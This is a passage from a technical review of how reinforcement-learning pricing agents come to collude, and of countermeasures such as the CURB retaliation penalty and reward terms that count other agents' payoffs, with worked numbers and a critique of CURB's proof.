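The total variation distance between the two columns of frequencies is half the sum of their absolute differences, which here is 0.50. The distance is 0 if the agent prices the same way whatever its rival did last, and 1 if the prices it charges after a defection never overlap with those it charges after cooperation. CURB uses the distance only if the agent's average price is lower after a defection, because punishment in this game is a price cut.

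The agent then trains on the reward

$$\tilde r_j=r_j-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}_j,$$

where $r_j$ is its profit, $\mathrm{TV}_j$ is the distance and $\lambda$ is a penalty strength that the designer chooses. If the agent has several rivals, CURB uses the largest of the distances. Sivachandran and Paleja divide all profits by the monopoly profit, so the monopoly profit is 1 and the Nash profit is 0.66. With $\lambda=0.2$, the agent in the example loses 0.10 per round, a tenth of the monopoly profit.

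This penalty discourages retaliation but does not encourage undercutting. CURB therefore also trains the agents on invented experiences in which their own price cuts go unpunished, a step that Sivachandran and Paleja call belief injection.

### The theorem

The formal argument starts from Abreu's penal codes. A punishment deters only if it costs the deviator something, and it can do that only if the punisher behaves differently after a defection. Sivachandran and Paleja turn this into a lower bound on the distance:

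$$\mathrm{TV}_j\;\ge\;\varepsilon^*=\frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta^*}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the discounted profit the deviator loses from punishment, and the denominator is the range of profits a firm can earn in one round. In the pricing game, that range is about 1 in normalised units. If firms collude at the monopoly price and punish with one round at the Nash price, $\Delta^*$ is 0.34 and the bound is about 0.017. Permanent punishment raises $\Delta^*$ to 6.8 and the bound to about 0.34.

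Some labels will be wrong. The theorem allows for this with an error rate $\alpha$, the largest share of rounds under either label that really belong to the other phase. It concerns fixed points of Q-learning, meaning sets of values, and the policies they imply, that further learning would leave unchanged. If

$$\lambda\;>\;\lambda^*=\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\varepsilon^*-2\alpha},$$

then every fixed point that takes the form of a simple penal code is trivial. In a trivial code, the punishment paths are identical to the cooperative path, so nobody retaliates. Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that charging the Nash price after every history is a fixed point. Such a policy ignores the rival's last price and therefore incurs no penalty.

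The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be less than half of $\varepsilon^*$. For one-round punishments, fewer than 0.9% of the labels of either kind can be wrong. A median split is unlikely to be that accurate, since it labels nearly half of all prices as defections when agents price at random. The proofs cover only two players, and they do not show that learning reaches a fixed point or that the price there is competitive.

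### Results in the pricing game

Sivachandran and Paleja ran each condition with 20 random seeds. In the two-firm market, tabular agents trained for 3 million rounds, with these results (mean ± standard deviation):

| Condition | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.8142 ± 0.0618 | 1.8239 ± 0.0669 | 0.8824 ± 0.1067 |
| Price-Directed Prominence | 1.4464 ± 0.0213 | 1.7198 ± 0.1266 | 0.0706 ± 0.0786 |
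| Dynamic version of the same rule | 1.5164 ± 0.1171 | 1.5671 ± 0.1317 | 0.0426 ± 0.0408 |
| CURB, $\lambda=0.2$ | 1.4729 ± 0.0000 | 1.4748 ± 0.0082 | 0.0029 ± 0.0124 |
| CURB, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.4729 ± 0.0000 | 1.4748 ± 0.0082 | 0.0020 ± 0.0086 |

With CURB, the index falls from 0.88 to almost zero. The means and standard deviations in each CURB row are consistent with 19 runs ending exactly at the Nash price and one run ending with the second firm one grid step higher. The paper's appendix gives the marginal cost as zero, but this appears to be a mistake, because a zero marginal cost would put the Nash price near 0.50 instead of 1.473.

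The two prominence conditions are platform rules that decide which seller customers see. Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents under each rule, then measured their prices in the ordinary market without it. This is a severe test, because a platform would normally leave such a rule in force. The CURB figures, by contrast, come from the last tenth of training, when the penalty still applied. No experiment removed the penalty and let the agents continue learning, so it is unclear how long competitive prices would last without it.

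The index also makes the platform rules look better than the prices do. Two firms charging the average prices in the table would score about 0.13 under the basic rule and 0.23 under the dynamic one. The reported average scores can be lower because a high-priced firm facing a low-priced one earns little, which reduces the pair's average profit. Its customers still pay well above the Nash price.

A sweep over penalty strengths showed a fairly sharp threshold. At $\lambda=0.05$ the agents colluded about as much as they did without CURB, at 0.10 they colluded somewhat less, and at 0.2 and 0.5 the index was close to zero. The result at 0.2 is surprising because a penalty of that strength can't work by making collusion worse than competition. The distance cannot exceed 1, so two firms that collude at the monopoly price and retaliate whenever they can still receive at least 0.80 per round after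 the penalty, compared with 0.66 for two firms at the Nash price.

At $\lambda=0.2$, CURB's penalty alone reduced collusion only partially, and its belief injection alone left the index near its level without any intervention. This is what one would expect if retaliation keeps prices high, because invented experiences of unpunished price cuts have little effect while real price cuts still meet retaliation. Since the penalty alone wasn't enough, the theorem, which covers only the penalty, doesn't explain the main result.

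Sivachandran and Paleja also tried replacing total variation distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two sets of frequencies differ. At the same $\lambda$, total variation reduced collusion most, followed by the divergence scaled to run from 0 to 1, and then the unscaled divergence. This ranking may just reflect the size of the penalty. In the three-price example, the measures are 0.50, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively, so the same $\lambda$ produces penalties of different sizes.

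With three firms, each agent's table has 50,625 entries, and training took 20 million rounds. Here $\lambda=0.2$ reduced collusion only partially, while $\lambda=0.5$ brought the index close to zero. Deep Q-networks, one per firm with no shared weights, trained for a million rounds, and all three penalty strengths tried with them reduced collusion substantially.

The forced-deviation test gives the most direct evidence that the penalty removes retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja compared ordinary agents with agents trained on the penalty alone, at $\lambda=0.5$, and forced one agent in each pair to cut its price. The ordinary rival cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few rounds. The penalised rival did not react, and the agent forced to deviate returned to its old price alone. If prices in those runs were still above the Nash level, that agent gave up profit by returning,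 because it could have kept undercutting its unresponsive rival.

### Results when firms choose quantities

In the Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. Sivachandran and Paleja set the price to $200-q_1-q_2$ with no production costs, so a firm's profit is the price multiplied by its quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 66.7 units, the price is 66.7, and each firm earns 4,444. If the firms maximise joint profit, each produces 50 units, the price rises to 100, and each earns 5,000. Defection means producing more, so CURB labels quantities above the median as defections.

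Collusion can arise in this market under more than one algorithm. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses a family of learning rules in repeated Cournot competition. With enough patience and memory, and accurate enough monitoring, these rules can be set so that every firm earns more than the Nash profit in all the outcomes that survive as random noise in learning becomes very small. For identical firms, the index can come arbitrarily close to 1.

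The Cournot experiments again used 20 seeds and 3 million rounds. At $\lambda=0.5$, CURB reduced the index to zero. Sivachandran and Paleja compared this with a market in which demand varies at random and agents see only the market price, a change known to weaken collusion. This noisy market reduced the index less than CURB did, but the comparison is loose because the market was also about 50% larger, with a demand intercept of 290 or 310 instead of 200.

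### Whether the proof applies to Q-learning

All of these experiments used penalties of at most 0.5, far below the theorem's threshold $\lambda^*$. Since $\varepsilon^*$ can't exceed 1, $\lambda^*$ is at least the range of profits, which is about 1 in the pricing game. With perfect labels, $\lambda^*$ is about 3 for permanent punishment at the monopoly price and nearly 60 for one-round punishment. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the experiments don't contradict it, but it guarantees nothing about the reported runs.

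The proof has a more serious problem. Sivachandran and Paleja do not discuss it, and what follows is original analysis, not a published result. The proof treats the penalty as a constant that depends on the agent's whole policy and not on its price in any one round. A constant penalty lowers every entry in a Q-table by the same amount, so the ranking of prices does not change and the agent keeps choosing the same price in every state.

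The two-price game shows the consequence. Suppose both firms play grim trigger, the distance is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Each firm then pays 0.5 in every round, which lowers every long-run value by 0.5/0.05, or 10:

| Last round | Price now | Value without penalty | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charged 1.925 | 1.925 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Both charged 1.925 | 1.473 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| One firm had cut its price | 1.473 | 13.2 | 3.2 |
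| One firm had cut its price | 1.925 | 12.9 | 2.9 |

With or without the penalty, the agent prefers to cooperate after cooperation and punish after a cut, so grim trigger remains a fixed point. The same would be true with a penalty of 5 or 50, because raising $\lambda$ only lowers all four values together.

In their proof, Sivachandran and Paleja reach the opposite conclusion by comparing whole policies. They compare grim trigger, which is worth 10 after the penalty, with a policy that always charges 1.925. That policy never retaliates, so it incurs no penalty and is worth 20 against the same rival. They conclude that grim trigger can't be a fixed point. But a Q-learner doesn't compare whole policies. It tries one price in one round, while the rest of its policy, which determines the penalty, stays the same. If it charges 1.925 after a price cut, it earns 0.35 instead of 0.66 and still incurs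 the 0.5 penalty.

Research on performative reinforcement learning, which studies policies that change their environment, distinguishes these two standards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a policy as performatively optimal if it does best when each policy is judged in the environment it creates, and as performatively stable if it is the best response to the environment it has created. By these definitions, the CURB proof shows that grim trigger is not performatively optimal, while a fixed point of Q-learning only needs to be performatively stable.

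The gap between the two is a known problem in that field. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods, which repeatedly retrain an agent against the current environment, aim only for stable policies and can miss the optimal one. Even stability is hard to guarantee. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that known convergence results for repeated optimisation need strong assumptions about how sensitive rewards and transitions are to the policy.

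The experiments nevertheless worked, probably because the penalty in the running algorithm is not constant. CURB recalculates the distance every round from the 500-round window, after adding the agent's latest price. Early in training, about half of the window follows a defection, so one response changes the distance by about 0.004 at most. With $\lambda=0.2$, this changes the reward by less than 0.001 of the monopoly profit, far too little to guide learning. After 1.5 million rounds, agents price at random in only about one round in 400. If prices have otherwise settled, a window may contain a single defection, and the agent's response to it then determines the whole "after defection" column. Retaliating can immediately lower the reward by the full $\lambda$, and the reward stays lower until the defection leaves the window. The penalty then works much like a direct penalty on retaliation.

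The penalty could also lower prices without affecting retaliation. The initial values in the agents' tables are calculated from profits alone, without the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 per round reduces the long-run value of a price by 2, but only for prices that the agent has tried often. Other prices then look better, so the agent leaves its current price to try them. A control group that received the same penalties at times unrelated to its behaviour would separate this effect from the effect of penalising retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja did not run this control, but their forced-deviation test suggests that at least part of the penalty's effect is on retaliation.

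### High prices without retaliation

An agent that charges the monopoly price whatever its rival does incurs no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that their theorem allows both firms to do this, and added belief injection for that reason. Such prices would not last if the agents had accurate values for every price, since undercutting a rival that never reacts is profitable. But Q-learners can stop exploring before they learn this.

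Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen with any number of firms and any finite set of prices. Their agents start by valuing every price at zero and choose prices by softmax, which picks higher-valued prices more often but leaves some chance for the others. After a fixed period, the agents stop exploring and always choose the price with the highest value. With positive probability, every firm charges the high price throughout exploration, never tries undercutting, and then stays at the high price permanently, without any firm ever punishing another.

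The probability that Chica and colleagues can guarantee may be tiny, because it comes from a single sequence of choices and shrinks with every extra round of exploration. By the same argument, agents can lock in the competitive price. This kind of high price matters for CURB because it produces a distance of zero. Belief injection should help against such prices by supplying the missing experience of undercutting, but no theorem establishes how much of that experience is enough.

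Firms can also reach high prices without threats when both try to maximise profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues study a market that two sellers enter in turn. The first commits to a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival. The second then looks for a profitable policy against that algorithm, and can limit its search to policies that draw each price from a fixed distribution. Such a policy can't punish the first seller because it never reacts to that seller's prices. Prices still reach at least a constant fraction of the monopoly price, and both sellers share the gains. The proven fraction is small, but numerical evidence suggests it is about 0.74 or higher.

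CURB's penalty would hardly affect this pair. The second seller's distance is zero apart from sampling noise. The first seller reacts to its rival's long-run pattern of prices, so one more price should barely change its behaviour.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to calling this outcome collusion. He argues that collusion requires choices by both parties, and here one seller only learns the best reply to the demand it faces. He agrees that the prices are non-competitive and that a regulator would need to deal with the second seller. Sivachandran and Paleja define collusion by high payoffs and harm to third parties, in this case customers, so this outcome meets their definition even though their penalty would miss it.

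Ignoring rivals does not ensure competitive prices either. Wu and Zeevi study sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, with random noise, and leave rivals' prices out of their estimates. If these sellers vary their prices too little, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range. Of three simulated runs with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between.

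### Ordinary reactions and delayed punishment

The detector also penalises reactions unrelated to punishment. In the pricing game, a firm that makes the best one-round reply to its rival's last price charges less after a low price than after a high one, as a punisher does. The distance measured for this firm can reach 1, because total variation ignores how far apart prices are, so moving by one grid step counts as much as starting a price war. A firm at the Nash price incurs no penalty while its rival also stays there, but if the rival cuts its price because its costs have fallen, the detector penalises the firm for following.

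Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a stricter version of the same idea, in which the law would permit only algorithms that ignore competitors. They reject it as "far too limiting" because it would rule out algorithms that react to market conditions. CURB penalises such reactions instead of banning them, but the penalty still falls on firms that are competing.

Punishment is easier to tell apart from a best one-round reply in the Cournot game. When a rival produces more, the best one-round reply is to produce less, while a punisher would produce more, so CURB's check on the direction of the response can separate the two. In the pricing game both responses are price cuts, so the check can't distinguish them.

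Random variation and price cycles also cause errors. If an agent picks uniformly from 15 prices and ignores its rival, the distance between two samples of 250 rounds averages about 0.13. The direction check removes roughly half of these false readings. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, only 60% of pairs of trained agents settled on fixed prices, and the rest ended in a repeating cycle. The median rule can label the low phase of a cycle as defection even though neither agent has left its usual pattern.

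CURB can also miss delayed punishment because it checks only the next round. This hardly matters for the tabular agents in the experiments. Their policies depend only on the last pair of prices, so an agent that delayed punishment would usually have to change its own price immediately to keep a record of the defection, and CURB would detect that change. Agents with longer memories don't need to do this. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) trains deep Q-networks that receive a summary of the last eight rounds, including the direction and duration of the rival's recent price movement. Such a network could keep its price unchanged for two rounds after a price cut and then respond.

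Sivachandran and Paleja could extend the detector to cover more rounds, but it would need much more data. Eight rounds of cooperation or defection have 256 possible sequences, which leaves about two observations of each sequence in a 500-round window. Chance would then cause much larger false readings than with one round.

### Losing useful reciprocity

The conditional responses that CURB penalises also support cooperation that harms nobody. In Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, for example, an agent might invest only if its partner invested last time. This policy protects the agent from exploitation and gives its partner a reason to invest, but CURB would penalise it.

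Sivachandran and Paleja answer that a designer can define defection so that the penalty applies only to coordination that harms third parties. This requires the designer to know in advance which actions are harmful, and the median rule used in the experiments does not contain that information. An agent's reaction to the same action might also be harmful in one setting and helpful in another.

The paper suggests three other definitions of defection. One counts any departure from a known cooperative path, and another flags an agent that has recently out-earned its rivals by an unusual margin. The third counts an action as a defection if the most it could earn is no more than the Nash payoff. As written, this third definition does not work in the pricing game, because every price on the usual grid can earn more than the Nash profit of 0.223. Even the lowest price earns about 0.35 when the rival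 charges the highest. No price would count as a defection, so CURB would never impose a penalty.

### Who would adopt it

A firm that wants to maximise profit has no reason to train its pricing software with CURB. If both firms adopted it and prices fell from the monopoly level to the Nash level, each would lose about a third of its profit. Sivachandran and Paleja applied CURB to every agent in each market, so their experiments do not show what happens to a firm that adopts it alone. That firm's software would be penalised for reacting to its rival, while the rival remained free to punish it. It would also learn from invented experience that the rival does not punish its price cuts, when in fact the rival does.

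Frick describes the choice of pricing software as a meta-game, an idea from den Boer and colleagues in which firms choose algorithms by how well they expect them to do against rivals' algorithms. Firms would adopt CURB voluntarily only if it were a good choice in that game. Wu and Zeevi find that sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand estimates earn strictly more than sellers that ignore those prices when both kinds compete in the same market. Using rivals' prices to estimate demand is different from retaliating, but the result suggests that a firm would be reluctant to accept a penalty for using what it knows about its rivals.

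Having companies compete on the design of their algorithms may not be enough to prevent collusion either, according to *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025), which models two companies that use Q-learning.

However, people do not always adopt collusive software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could use an algorithm that colluded strongly with copies of itself. Some declined it and priced aggressively by hand, which reduced the earnings of those who had adopted it. When participants could override the algorithm, they often rejected its high prices. Access to the algorithm lowered market prices overall.

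In *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Hartline suggests that a regulator might want to require algorithms that provably reach competitive prices. One proposed test uses swap regret, which measures how much more a seller would have earned by replacing every use of one price with another. If swap regret vanishes for both sellers, average prices must become competitive. A regulator could estimate swap regret from what the sellers did in the market. But to enforce CURB, a regulator would have to inspect the training, including the value of $\lambda$, because a firm could use CURB with $\lambda=0.05$ and, judging by the experiments, collude about as much as before.

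A marketplace could instead weaken retaliation without the sellers' consent. Banerjee simulates an order book in which buyers commit in advance to buy from a seller that cuts its price enough, which protects some of that seller's sales from retaliation. Average prices fell from 11.75% above the Nash level to 6.23% above it. This was a smaller improvement than CURB achieved, but it required no change to the sellers' software.

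## Rewards that count other agents' payoffs

CURB penalises one pattern of behaviour and otherwise leaves each agent to pursue its own profit. A designer can also change whose profit the agent pursues. Suppose firm $i$ trains on the reward

$$u_i=\pi_i+w\,\pi_j,$$

where $w$ is the weight on its rival's profit. At $w=0$ the firm is selfish, at $w=1$ it maximises joint profit, and at a negative $w$ it gains when its rival loses. The weight exists only in training, and the firm still banks only $\pi_i$.

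### A positive weight

In the two-price game, the firm now learns from these rewards:

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.473 | 0.223 + 0.223$w$ | 0.368 + 0.118$w$ |
| Firm charges 1.925 | 0.118 + 0.368$w$ | 0.337 + 0.337$w$ |

Against a rival that cooperates by charging 1.925, cooperation is the better reply once

$$w\ge\frac{0.368-0.337}{0.337-0.118}\approx0.14.$$

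Against a rival that charges 1.473, cooperation costs the firm more and helps the rival less, so the weight must be higher:

$$w\ge\frac{0.223-0.118}{0.368-0.223}\approx0.72.$$

If both firms use a weight $w$ below 0.14, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.72, each firm does best to cooperate whatever the other does. Between these values the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Which one the firms reach depends on how they learn. If a firm's rival picks each price half the time, the firm does better by charging 1.925 once $w$ passes about 0.37.

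No threat is involved here. Agents with no memory could learn these high prices, and CURB's penalty would not affect them.

The sharp thresholds come from having only two prices. If firms can choose any price, the equilibrium of the one-round game satisfies

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-(1+w)\,q},$$

which is the Nash condition at $w=0$ and the monopoly condition at $w=1$. Any positive weight therefore raises prices. The equilibrium price is 1.53 at a weight of 0.14, 1.71 at 0.5 and 1.82 at 0.72. A weight of 0.5 already gives a collusion index of about 0.73. Charging exactly 1.925 is an equilibrium only at $w=1$: a weight of about 0.54 is enough to deter a cut to 1.66, but smaller cuts still pay.

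### Rewarding a firm for beating its rival

A negative weight makes undercutting more attractive. At $w=-1$, each firm trains on the difference between its own profit and its rival's. Charging 1.473 instead of 1.925 raises that difference by 0.25, whichever of the two prices the rival charges. If the firms can choose any price, the formula above gives $p-c=\mu$, a price of 1.25, which is well below the Nash price. Each firm then earns 0.122 instead of the 0.223 it earns at the Nash price, and consumer surplus rises from 0.715 to 0.929.

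At $w=-1$ the firms also have nothing to collude over, because their rewards always add up to zero. A smaller competitive term makes collusion harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out. Repeating the grim-trigger calculation with the altered two-price rewards gives a patience threshold of 0.71 at $w=-0.5$, compared with 0.21 for selfish firms. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could still sustain the monopoly price by threats until the weight fell to about −0.90.

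A firm has little reason to adopt such a term, because the firm would give up profit to hurt a rival. Han uses the same comparison between firms' profits to choose which experiences an agent replays, but does not change the reward.

### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion penalises differences between payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

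$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff and $N$ is the number of agents. The $\alpha$ term (envy) lowers an agent's reward when it earns less than others, and the $\beta$ term (guilt) lowers it when the agent earns more. Agents in these games earn at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older payoffs count for less.

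In the two-price version of the pricing game, a firm that undercuts alone earns 0.25 more than its rival. The guilt term makes this cut unprofitable once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.12. The envy term gives the rival an extra reason to match the cut, since continuing to charge 1.925 now lowers its reward by a further $0.25\alpha$. Neither term can remove mutual defection as an equilibrium, because the firms earn the same there and a firm that raised its price alone would earn less than its rival.

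When firms can choose any price, inequity aversion creates a range of one-round equilibria. At the top of the range, firms price as if they put a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ on each other's profit, and at the bottom as if the weight were $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. With those values, any common price from about 1.27 to 1.49 would be an equilibrium in the pricing game, and most of that range is below the Nash price. Han's inequity-averse agents priced above the Nash price, so the coefficients probably matter a lot. Envy might also support high prices in repeated play, because it makes responding promptly to price cuts more attractive.

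The 2018 experiments used an actor-critic method to train agents in two grid-world games, Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents in each. Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so greedy agents can strip an area permanently. Agents in both games can fine each other, which takes 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the reward of the agent fined.

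Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, but only when most of the agents were guilty. Envy worked in Harvest even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined agents that took too much, though the fines greatly reduced the group's reward. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, the benefit disappeared. They concluded that inequity aversion helps partly by giving an agent an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up much later.

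Later work also suggests that envy is risky. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents in Commons Harvest, a version of the same game, and their collective return averaged −1,935. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The learning algorithm, map and coefficients differed from those used in 2018, so this isn't a failed replication, but it shows that this reward term can produce very poor results when agents can hurt each other.

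Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality. For two agents their reward is

$$u=\left(a\,r_{\text{self}}^{\rho}+(1-a)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of $\rho$ give more importance to whichever agent has less. They applied it to expected future returns rather than past payoffs, and reported higher collective reward and more equality in Cleanup and Harvest than inequity-averse agents achieved.

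Designers usually set all these weights by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated a guilt weight of 1.118 from changes in the reported happiness of 40 people in a public brain-imaging study. Agents with that weight came closest to matching how often people made safe choices in a simulated lottery. The underlying effect was small, and there is no reason to expect a weight estimated from happiness to be right for profits.

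### The smallest share that resolves a dilemma

Agents can also hand over part of their actual payoff. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, studied contracts in which each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i'=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

They call a dilemma resolved when cooperation is the best action whatever the others do, and look for the largest share $s$ of its own payoff that each agent can keep while meeting this condition. For two agents, keeping a share $s$ creates the same incentives as putting a weight of $w=(1-s)/s$ on the other agent's payoff. In the two-price game, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if firms keep at most 88% of their profit, but cooperation is also the best reply to a price cutter only if they keep at most 58%.

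Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating gives the other agent 3. The critical share there is three quarters whether or not the other agent cooperates, because an agent always gives up the same amount by cooperating. In the pricing game, an agent gives up 0.03 by cooperating with a cooperator and 0.10 by cooperating with a defector, so that game has two thresholds.

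How much of its payoff each agent can keep also depends on which agents it helps. If three agents each split the benefit of 3 equally between the other two, each can keep only three fifths of its payoff. If each agent instead gives the whole benefit to one neighbour in a ring, each can still keep only three fifths under equal sharing. A contract in which each agent transfers part of its payoff only to the agent whose help it needs lets everyone keep three quarters.

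In more complicated games nobody can calculate the threshold, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training. They began with agents that had learned to be selfish, then lowered $s$ in steps of 18 million moves each. With seven agents and five random seeds, the results near the threshold were:

| Game | Share kept | Mean collective reward |
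|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.33 | 295 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 | 540 |
| Clean Up | 0.29 | 4,173 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 | 4,613 |

The estimated critical share is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The jump in Commons Harvest is large, but the jump in Clean Up is small enough that more seeds might move the estimate. These shares are less drastic than they sound because each agent divides what it gives up among six others. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward counts each co-player's reward at about 0.4 of its own.

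Starting from selfish agents makes this a demanding test. Agents that had never met others learned to cooperate at somewhat higher values of $s$, though more slowly. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help, because the option that looked prosocial was in each agent's own long-run interest and the hard part was discovering this.

The contracts in this work must be binding, and payoffs must be in a currency that everyone values equally. Competing firms could meet both conditions, but a contract to swap profits is an explicit agreement, which competition law already covers, whereas putting a weight on other agents' payoffs in the training reward requires no contract.

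### Observing the other agent's payoff

An agent can use any of these rewards only if it knows what the others earned. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents this information, but firms seldom have it. In the standard pricing game, as Frick describes it, agents observe only market prices and their own profits.

Mohamed and colleagues had agents estimate each other's rewards instead of observing them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies that predictor to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. In Clean Up with five agents, averaged over eight seeds, this worked about as well as seeing the true rewards and sometimes divided the work more fairly. The most productive group saw true rewards and had a simple prosocial term. It collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest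 agent earned nothing and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with inequity aversion and estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

That version also included a forecast of how well each agent would do next, so that an agent that had just cleaned the river was not treated as poor because its apples had yet to grow. When agents could see only part of the map, the forecasts became misleading and cooperation under inequity aversion collapsed. A variant that left the reward unchanged and used the forecasts to weight policy updates kept working.

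The method would be exact in the standard duopoly because the two firms are identical. A firm that earned 0.368 by charging 1.473 while its rival charged 1.925 can use that figure as the rival's profit when the prices are reversed. If the rival's unit cost were 0.9 instead of 1, the firm would underestimate the rival's profit by 0.1 per unit sold, but the estimate might still be accurate enough to learn from.

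Rules against using competitors' private data would not stop a firm from estimating its rival's profit from public prices and its own accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) quotes one such rule, a bill that US senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024 to ban any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". The paper itself suggests penalising the rewards of Q-learning agents, with a penalty that depends on the market's parameters.

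### Prosocial agents among selfish ones

An agent that values others' payoffs is easy to exploit. In the two-price game, a firm with a weight above 0.72 charges 1.925 even when its selfish rival charges 1.473, so it earns 0.118 and the rival earns 0.368. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their guilty agents.

Prosociality can also pay, however. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, showed that making a single agent prosocial raises the chance that a group reaches the good outcome in a stag hunt, and can raise that agent's own payoff. Something similar happens in the pricing game when firms can choose any price. These are the one-round equilibria when only firm 1 has a weight on its rival's profit:

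| Firm 1's weight | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.54 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.217 | 0.384 |

A weight of 0.5 raises the prosocial firm's own profit by about 6%. Its higher price leads the selfish rival to charge more too, and the rival's increase adds more to the prosocial firm's profit than the lost sales take away. The rival gains far more, and both gains come from customers paying higher prices. A firm interested only in profit might therefore choose a moderately prosocial reward for its software. These are equilibrium calculations, and Q-learners could end up at different prices.

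One answer to exploitation is to make the concern for others conditional. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators, which receive the extra reward

$$r^{R}_t=B_{t-1}\times VI_t.$$

$VI_t$ is the effect of the Reciprocator's latest action on the other agent's expected return, compared with the effect of what it would usually do. $B$ is a running balance that rises when the other agent helps the Reciprocator and falls when it does harm. It moves back towards zero when the Reciprocator returns the help or harm. The extra reward is positive whenever $VI_t$ and $B$ have the same sign, so the Reciprocator learns to repay both help and harm in kind.

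In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners scored −1.98 each. An ordinary learner facing a Reciprocator scored −1.06, and the Reciprocator scored −1.03. The most sophisticated opponent, which had practised on thousands of earlier training runs, did only slightly better than the Reciprocator, scoring −0.98 to its −1.06. Cooperation was less steady when agents learned from sampled play. Once the partner became predictable, its measured influence shrank and the Reciprocator gradually returned to exploiting it, until the resulting harm restored the extra reward.

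Zhou and colleagues did not test a pricing game, but the formula indicates what would happen in one. A rival's price cut makes $B$ negative. If the firm then cuts its own price, it hurts the rival, so $VI$ is also negative and the product of the two is a positive bonus. The bonus shrinks as $B$ returns to zero. This would train firms to punish price cuts and then forgive them, the behaviour that CURB penalises.

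Reciprocators also need to know the other agent's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the case where an agent knows only its own rewards and must still sustain cooperation and resist exploitation.

### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

All the terms so far change what agents want. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, adds a reward that speeds up learning without doing so. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent

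$$F(s,s')=\delta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

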